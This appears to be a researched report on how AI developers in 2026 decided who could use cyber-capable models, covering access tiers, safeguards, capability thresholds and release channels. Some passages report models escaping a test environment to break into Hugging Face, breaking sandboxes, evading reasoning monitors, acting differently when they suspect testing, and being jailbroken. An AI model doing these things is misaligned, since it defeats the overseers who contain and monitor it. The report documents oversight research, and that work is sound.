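# AI developers' release decisions as de facto policy for dual-use capabilities

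## What does it mean to release a dual-use AI model?

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that can be used for both protective and harmful purposes. One example is finding flaws in software, which defenders do to repair computer systems and attackers do to break into them. By 2026 a few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had built cyber-capable models, which do this work at or above the level of skilled specialists. Each company then had to make a release decision, which covers who can use the model, when, through which channel (such as a chat product or a programming interface that lets other software call the model), and under which safeguards.

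### One search for flaws, two uses

If every room door in a hotel has the same lock, with a small gap beside the latch, the gap is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the maker never meant to allow. A strip of plastic bent to reach through the gap and slide the latch back is an exploit, a working method for using the flaw. Until the maker has a fix to offer, the flaw is a zero-day, so called because the maker has had zero days to prepare. The patch is the metal plate the maker eventually sends out to cover the gap, and it protects only the doors where someone has installed it.

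A locksmith working for the hotel and a burglar would study this lock in the same way. Both would look for the gap and bend strips of plastic until one opened the door. The locksmith would then tell the maker and otherwise keep quiet until the plates had gone out, while the burglar would tell nobody. In software, the locksmith's practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. More is at stake there, because every copy of a program has the same flaw and an attacker can often reach many copies over the internet.

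GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026, can help both defenders and attackers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux findings to the code's maintainers, along with proposed patches. Someone who kept the same vulnerabilities and exploits secret could use them for attacks.

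### From internal use to open weights

Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorts AI systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. More openness makes outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control. For a cyber-capable model, it matters a great deal whether the developer can still monitor its use, change it or withdraw it after release.

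| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Employees | All use, if it has built the monitoring | Everything |
| Vetted partners | People and organisations the developer picks | Use on its own servers; very little once a partner holds a copy | Access to its own servers; for copies, only what a contract allows |
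| Hosted access with tight safeguards | Customers, for permitted uses | Requests, answers and account behaviour | Rules, quotas, blocked functions, accounts |
| General hosted access | Almost anyone who opens an account | The same, across a far larger crowd | The same, though a banned user may come back under another name |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | Nothing that happens on other people's machines | Future versions only |

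A company can use a model internally without releasing it to outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A model can also cause harm before any outsider has access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

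A developer's control over vetted partners' access depends largely on where the model runs. The developer can close an account on its own servers, but a partner who holds a copy can pass it on. Solaiman points out that even hosted models are open to some unauthorized use, because people share logins and screens and no developer can fully monitor for that. The risk is greater with copies. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

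Hosting a model lets its developer detect misuse and cut off access. In a submission to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to support cyberattacks. If those groups had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. However, closing an account stops future use but does nothing about an exploit the user has already saved. As Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, users can also probe hosted safeguards and sometimes get around them, while honest customers may have to show the provider their data or may be excluded by its prices or eligibility rules.

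Safeguards also block legitimate users. When OpenAI limited the cyber abilities of its model Astra, it acknowledged that the limits would stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). As with the hotel lock, a request to find a weakness looks much the same whoever makes it, so a filter can't reliably separate legitimate requests from harmful ones.

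Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer control how the model is used. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes open weights as having "no undo button". Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards at little cost by training it a little further on new data, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Open weights also have benefits, among which OpenAI listed academic study of how models work inside, use on a person's own device, and freedom to adapt a model to a new purpose. The largest models are somewhat harder to misuse because they need machines that most people lack, but this hardly slows a well-funded attacker.

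A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again afterward. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, treats this asymmetry as a factor to weigh when the consequences of release are very uncertain, and it is a fair reason to start with a mostly closed model. Keeping a model fully closed may reduce misuse, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that it can also leave the defensive benefit narrow, impossible for outsiders to reproduce and dependent on one vendor's private choice of recipients.

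### From staged release to structured access

Developers worked out these options on models far weaker than those of 2026. The early landmark is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company declined to release the trained model, citing concerns about malicious use, and published a much smaller one instead. By May, OpenAI had changed its plan to a "staged release", according to MIT Technology Review.

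*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse of the smaller versions, and it gave four research institutions early access to study the risks. Its staff watched public forums and found some talk of misuse but almost no sign that anyone was acting on it. They conceded that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing.

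OpenAI only partly controlled the delay. A student in Munich rebuilt GPT-2 and, after talking with researchers, decided not to publish it. Students at Brown University also rebuilt it and did publish, partly to show that it was feasible. For the most part, OpenAI could not find out how far other attempts had got, and by the time of its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, other groups had already put out larger models. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the effect of one publication decision often depends on what others decide, and they called for better communication between AI organisations. The reception was mixed. EFF, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but objected to hints of danger without supporting evidence.

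When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and sold access through an API, at first to approved customers in a private beta. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for its research, most organisations could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and a hosted service made it easier to respond to misuse. Staff reviewed each application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was and who its end users would be, and OpenAI cut off access for uses such as spam and harassment. OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to keep the weights, so we can learn little from this case about which a developer would put first if they conflicted.

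In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) turned this practice into a theory. Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between user and model, in which the developer limits harmful uses and prevents the user from getting around those limits by modifying or copying the model. The argument is that a model is both a file and a tool, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

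Releasing part of the file, by contrast, is a very poor way to prevent bad uses while allowing good ones. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code that produces text. Users got no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the model's full output. Shevlane also classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because its smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks too and anyone could alter them.

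One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replies that publishing a model does not share out that power either, because it lets each person use the model but gives them no say over how others use it. Governments or independent bodies could share out the power by setting the rules for access. This seems right as a reply to the case for open release, but a developer that acts before such rules exist still has the power that the critics describe.

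When GPT-2 came out in 2019, everyone outside a few partner institutions got the same small model on the same day. By 2026 the leading US developers were giving different versions of a capability to different people at the same time, so whether a capability had been released depended on the user. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes how the public versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 restricted high-risk cyber uses. Both companies offered less restricted versions only to vetted security professionals. The best-known schemes for selected users are Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

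### How a capability threshold leads to a release decision

Large developers choose among these options with the help of a company safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of capability to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, provides for risk reports and external review. GovAI welcomed the risk reports in version 3.0 but cautioned that they still rest largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

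OpenAI's procedure shows how a developer decides whether to release a model. Staff test the model and compare the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and advises top management on whether to deploy. A board committee provides oversight.

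On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it immediately tightened the rules for its own staff. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and kept many training and testing jobs on hold until they met a stricter security standard. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the rating, which meant that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing it along the way. Two days later OpenAI released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

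The Critical rating raised the standard of safeguards OpenAI had to meet before releasing the model to the public, but it did not prevent the release. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which had the same rating, only to vetted customers. OpenAI also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The threshold determines how much protection a model needs, but OpenAI judges whether that protection is good enough and for which users.

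The company can also rewrite the test. In March 2024 OpenAI described a stricter-sounding rule that required its safeguards to reduce a High or Critical risk to "Medium" or lower before deployment. The 2025 version sets no such fixed level, and OpenAI announced a further revision in August 2026. Laws have begun to influence these documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices line up with requirements in California and the EU, while keeping its own framework as the foundation. Other developers set different thresholds, and some publish little about how they test. The Centre for Future Generations observed in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous for open release.

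## How did the leading developers distribute their cyber-capable models?

In April 2026, a week apart, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced who could use their strongest models for cybersecurity work. Anthropic limited access to about fifty organisations it had picked. OpenAI invited anyone who defends computer systems to apply, and said it would judge applicants mainly by verifying their identity. By November the two policies had become similar. Both companies sold the public a strong model with tight cyber safeguards and gave vetted users a version that refused fewer requests.

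### Anthropic picks its partners

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. The model is general-purpose, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

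Anthropic shared the model through a restricted access programme called Project Glasswing. Its announcement named Anthropic itself and eleven other organisations: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and could use the model on their own code and on open-source code. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover this use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

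Anthropic started with so few recipients because it expected other developers to build equally capable models before long, and feared that some would release them carelessly. In its view, defenders needed to fix as many flaws as they could before that happened. A general release would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block its most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model, where a mistake would do less damage.

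By June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If the head start is that short, it makes sense to start with the code that the most people rely on, which is roughly how Anthropic chose its next partners. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. They included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and many vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

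Anthropic said that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising such organisations is a sensible way to allocate a scarce resource, because one patch to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But an organisation outside the programme could not work out whether it would qualify. The 100 million figure was not a minimum, since it applied to most of the new partners rather than all of them, and the announcement does not explain how Anthropic made its estimates. A small water company would presumably have ranked low, however old its software, and would have depended on its suppliers being partners.

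About 200 organisations were part of Glasswing at the time, but Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

### OpenAI checks identities

OpenAI had started earlier, with a weaker model. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model trained to refuse clearly malicious requests and monitored by classifiers, separate automated systems that look for suspicious activity. These safeguards also hinder honest work, so OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme in which people could verify their identity to face fewer obstacles. Researchers who needed a still more permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

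OpenAI said it expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and it wanted defenders to have its best tools first. Anthropic gave a similar reason two months later, but the companies disagreed about how many defenders they could trust in the meantime.

On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to base access on clear, objective criteria such as identity verification, and to automate the checks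 over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted the plan with Anthropic's much narrower rollout and reported that Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

That principle applied in full only to the lower tiers. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, while other verified users could only request it. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up to support the wider programme. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also on Anthropic's launch list, so the two selection rules brought in some of the same large companies. OpenAI also gave credits to smaller specialists, such as the security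 research firm Trail of Bits, and let the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes evaluate GPT-5.4-Cyber.

An identity check shows who an applicant is, but not what they intend to do, so a criminal with a clean record and a real passport might pass. OpenAI therefore combined the check with other signs of trustworthiness and monitored what people did once they had access. Because it relied on this monitoring, it warned that permissive models might not be available where it could not see how they were used. Anthropic's approach of hand-picking 200 well-known organisations will rarely let in a criminal, but it leaves out nearly all honest defenders.

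In May, OpenAI added a third level of access, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the three levels differed. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on. But when the user asked to run the exploit against a live website, it offered only a safe way to check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the live attack and tested it on a practice system.

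OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more willing to help with cybersecurity tasks, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Nearly everyone could therefore use a model with similar skills, and OpenAI restricted access only to the more willing version. Anthropic was still restricting access to its whole model at that point, but it changed its approach a month later.

### One model, two names

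In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the general public, and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone in under three months from limiting such a model to a handful of organisations to selling a version to everyone. Anthropic said it had been improving the safeguards for months, so the work was presumably almost finished on 2 June, but readers of that day's announcement had no way to know that a public release was a week away.

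Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. In Fable, classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. Fable was open to anyone, except during a suspension that the US government ordered that June. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic released it, in collaboration with the US government, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

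Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious. It expected them to flag some harmless requests, but said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, and the share would surely be far higher for someone who does security work all day.

Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on its tests of offensive cyber tasks with the classifiers blocking requests, but nobody in those tests was trying to get around the classifiers, so the result is weak evidence of how they would fare against a determined attacker. Tests by outsiders who did try are better evidence. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find, spent more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first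 test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch users before they did much harm.

In August, Anthropic gave more customers the benefit of Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is riskiest because a malicious user can try to steer the model, while a customer who receives only a list of suggested patches has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code, and began working with security firms to build the model into their products. The customer chooses the code, the model runs in the background, and the customer receives a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a proposed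 fix. Attackers could use such a list too, so much of the safety of this approach depends on ensuring that customers scan only code they own.

The split continued with version 5.2 of both models, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic rated its safeguards as equally robust. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's recommended model for everyday tasks, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote stating that Mythos 5.2 was roughly level with Opus 5.5 at finding vulnerabilities on Anthropic's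 other evaluations.

This changed what "restricted" meant by the end of the year. In April, Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's other models, and people outside Glasswing had no access to that ability. By November, models that anyone could pay for had the ability, but Anthropic still limited who was permitted to use it, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

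OpenAI reorganised its own tiers on 10 August under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), approved users of Daybreak Blue get OpenAI's general models without the outer layer of safeguards that screens cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends this tier to most defenders, for jobs such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red is for people whose authorised work includes attacking systems to test them, and it offers models with special cyber training. The first new one was GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. (OpenAI had first given Sol to only 20 government-approved partners, in June.)

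To show the difference between the tiers, OpenAI wrote a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, and counted how many each model would carry out.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

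The first two rows differ so little because Blue removes only the outer filter, and Sol's training still leads it to refuse the most dangerous requests. OpenAI chose requests of exactly that kind for the test, so Blue could still have been useful for everyday defence despite the 2.0% figure. But a Blue user who needed a full exploit chain was hardly better off than a member of the public.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how much Red permits. A user asks for a program that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser, which can give someone access to the owner's accounts. Sol refused, with or without Blue access, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Both professional testers and thieves write such tools, though the testers have their clients' permission. In May, OpenAI had said that its safeguards would continue to block credential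 theft for Trusted Access users. Once a model will write this program, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on vetting users well and monitoring what they do.

OpenAI required users to verify their identity and provide legal attestations, limited them to approved uses, and monitored their accounts. From 1 September, it also required individual users to adopt hardware security keys, because a stolen Daybreak account would be valuable to an attacker.

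OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber, despite its extra training, did worse than Sol at finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because its reports were shorter. Sol with Blue access also did best on one test of exploit development under the standard limit on steps.

The timing puzzled some observers, because OpenAI had announced only three days earlier that its next model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities, and had paused some work on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that there was no contradiction. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, below Critical, and its framework bases its rules on a model's capability, not on who gets to use it. That reading of the framework is correct, but a model's danger also depends on how willing it is to help and who is asking, as OpenAI had argued in April. The framework measured capability far more exactly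 than it measured the other two factors.

### Releasing Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

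By 1 September, OpenAI had the evidence it needed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

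No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating, and the company began releasing Astra two days later. It had to guard against two dangers, the first of which was that someone would use Astra for an attack. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. It still complied with the other 8.5% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI had other safeguards, including classifiers and account monitoring, so the share that succeeds in practice should be lower, but an attacker can try many times.

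The second danger was that the model would do something harmful on its own, which vetting users does little to prevent. OpenAI set traps based on the July attack on Hugging Face to see whether a model facing a very hard task would break into nearby systems instead of solving it. Sol fell into the traps in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Since OpenAI relied partly on such monitors, this somewhat weakened the case for release. Anthropic faced the same problem with its restricted models. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside its permitted area in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%, according to Help Net Security, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced more suspicion that it was being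 tested.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. A limited set of Daybreak organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of "alpha testers". A spokesperson told Forlini that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies in the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to offer the functions more widely through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in how the model behaved.

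OpenAI's decision in September to pick the testers itself, and to describe them only in general terms, is hard to reconcile with its objection in April to anyone deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves. The April post had also announced a limited start for GPT-5.4-Cyber and warned that more permissive models would need tighter controls, and OpenAI presented the alpha group as temporary. The April principle seems to be a long-term aim that OpenAI sets aside each time it has a new and more worrying model. But new models arrived every two or three months, and OpenAI hand-picked or specially vetted the users of its most powerful cyber tools at almost every point in the year. The principle would therefore have been of little use to a defender who was always one model behind.

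In November, OpenAI likewise offered GPT-6 Cyber only to select Daybreak Red customers, so even approval for the highest tier did not guarantee access. On one test of attacks over a network, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI said Daybreak as a whole included thousands of security professionals, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

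### Anthropic opens applications

While OpenAI was hand-picking testers, Anthropic was moving towards published entry rules. Its Cyber Verification Program already let security professionals use its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos to the programme and split it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the requirements for each tier.

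Defense Access is for analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming flaws. An independent researcher on an ordinary paid plan can apply with a passport or similar document and perhaps a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. Six months earlier, most people could use a Mythos model only if they worked for one of about fifty organisations.

Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply, each for up to 75 users. A testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as a recent credit in the public vulnerability catalogue for reporting a flaw. A small firm without one can instead show that it has existed for a year, has two certified testers and has done recent work for clients. These rules favour people already established in the profession, but a firm can read them and see which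 requirements it doesn't meet.

Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and is meant for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and the networks that banks use to transfer money. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. A team must show that it is authorized to attack such systems and that the middle tier does not cover its work; running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier. In all tiers, Anthropic normally keeps users' data for a time so that it can look for misuse.

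Anthropic had therefore changed how it decided who got access. In June it considered how many people an attack on an organisation could hurt, but in October it asked who the applicants were, what work they did and whether they had permission to do it. This brought it much closer to OpenAI's approach. Both companies still made the final decisions on access, and Anthropic reserved the right to narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it saw activity that broke its policies.

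Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) anticipated this convergence in June. It described selective access as a way for developers to control their most cyber-capable models while making money from them. A security firm's success had long depended on its talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depended on whether an AI company would give it access to these models.

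### Other developers and other fields

Google, Amazon and Microsoft were launch partners in Project Glasswing, so each used a model from one of its main competitors in AI. They also sold that model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, to participants through their cloud platforms. Anthropic's choice of partners extended well beyond security firms and gave several of the largest technology companies an early look at what the model could do.

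Anyone, including attackers, could use Chinese open-weight models without applying for access. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but they refused, according to Forlini. It then turned to an open-source Chinese model. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, The Vanguard USA reports.

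Anthropic treated biology much as it treated cybersecurity. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, because the same skills that help design gene therapies could help someone design a dangerous virus. In Anthropic's tests, without any training for the task, its models beat specialised ones at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a harmless virus that carries gene therapies. The company planned to give a small number of researchers a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. By November, organisations could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Splitting the safeguards by field is sensible because biologists don't need to write exploits.

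### The decisions side by side

| Developer | Date (2026) | Who got access | Selection rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 February | Verified users of GPT-5.3-Codex; invited researchers for more permissive models | Identity check, plus an invitation for the higher level | Get strong tools to defenders before similar models spread |
| Anthropic | 7 April | Eleven outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations, for Mythos Preview | Anthropic chose builders and maintainers of critical software | Fix flaws before others have such models; safeguards not ready |
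| OpenAI | 14 April | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in Trusted Access; vetted users for GPT-5.4-Cyber | Identity checks, with further vetting for the top tier | Avoid deciding centrally who may defend themselves |
| OpenAI | 7 May | Defenders of critical infrastructure, for GPT-5.5-Cyber | Stronger verification in a limited preview | Support specialised work that other models refuse |
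| Anthropic | 2 June | About 150 more organisations, for Mythos Preview | Estimated harm of an attack, over 100 million people for most | Protect the code that most people rely on |
| Anthropic | 9 June | The public for Fable 5; Glasswing users for Mythos 5 | None for Fable; existing membership for Mythos | New safeguards make a general release safe enough |
| OpenAI | 10 August | Approved defenders for Daybreak Blue; approved offensive testers for Red and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Identity, authorised work and account security | Equip defenders before attackers use AI at scale |
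| OpenAI | 1–3 September | Daybreak organisations, then paying users, for GPT-6 Astra; unnamed testers for its advanced cyber functions | OpenAI picked the testers from those who protect critical infrastructure | Learn how the model behaves before giving more people its full abilities |
| Anthropic | 6 October | Approved individuals and organisations, for Mythos 5.1 and other models | Published requirements in three tiers, with US government review for the highest | Let security teams apply for the access their work needs |
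| OpenAI | 5 November | Select Daybreak Red customers, for GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI chose among approved customers | Help security teams find and fix flaws |
| Anthropic | 9 November | The public for Fable 5.2; verified organisations and individuals for Mythos 5.2 | None for Fable; the verification programmes for Mythos | Block high-risk requests for the public while vetted users do specialist work |

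## Which channels may carry a cyber-capable model?

A developer can offer the same model through a chat product, a coding tool, an API, another company's cloud, or an agent service, which runs the model on long tasks with little supervision. The channel affects how much the developer knows about the user, how much the user can automate, and whom the developer can cut off when something goes wrong.

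Someone typing into a chat window sends a few requests at a time from one account. A program that uses an API can send thousands, and many may come from people using a product built by the API customer, whom the model's developer has never dealt with. If one of those people is preparing an attack, the developer can stop them by closing the customer's account, but the product's other users also lose access to the model.

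Some business customers also have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer stores no prompts or outputs. This arrangement is added to a channel such as an API, but it belongs in the same comparison because it greatly changes what the developer can see.

| Channel | What the developer can see | How much a user can automate | What the developer can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | One signed-in account and its conversations | Little, since a person usually types each request | The account |
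| Coding tool | The account, and the code and commands that pass through the model | A lot, since the model can work alone on a long task | The account, or its access to the stronger model |
| API | The customer's traffic, but its individual users only if the customer labels them | Almost anything the customer can pay for | One labelled user, or the whole organisation |
| Agent service | The agent's session, but not always the systems it acts on | Whole jobs, with nobody present between steps | The session's access to the model |
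| Third-party cloud | Whatever the cloud company's systems pass on | As much as with an API | The customer's approval for less restricted models |
| Zero data retention | Each request as it arrives, with no stored history | As much as with an API | Single requests, users or organisations that set off live checks |
| Open weights | Nothing | As much as the user's hardware allows | Nothing |

### OpenAI delays the API

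OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, by channel. From 5 February 2026, paying ChatGPT users could run it in every version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2026). The company said it was still working to enable API access safely. Goldman (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that full API access would have let customers automate the model at scale. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the API release to 24 February, 19 days after the launch.

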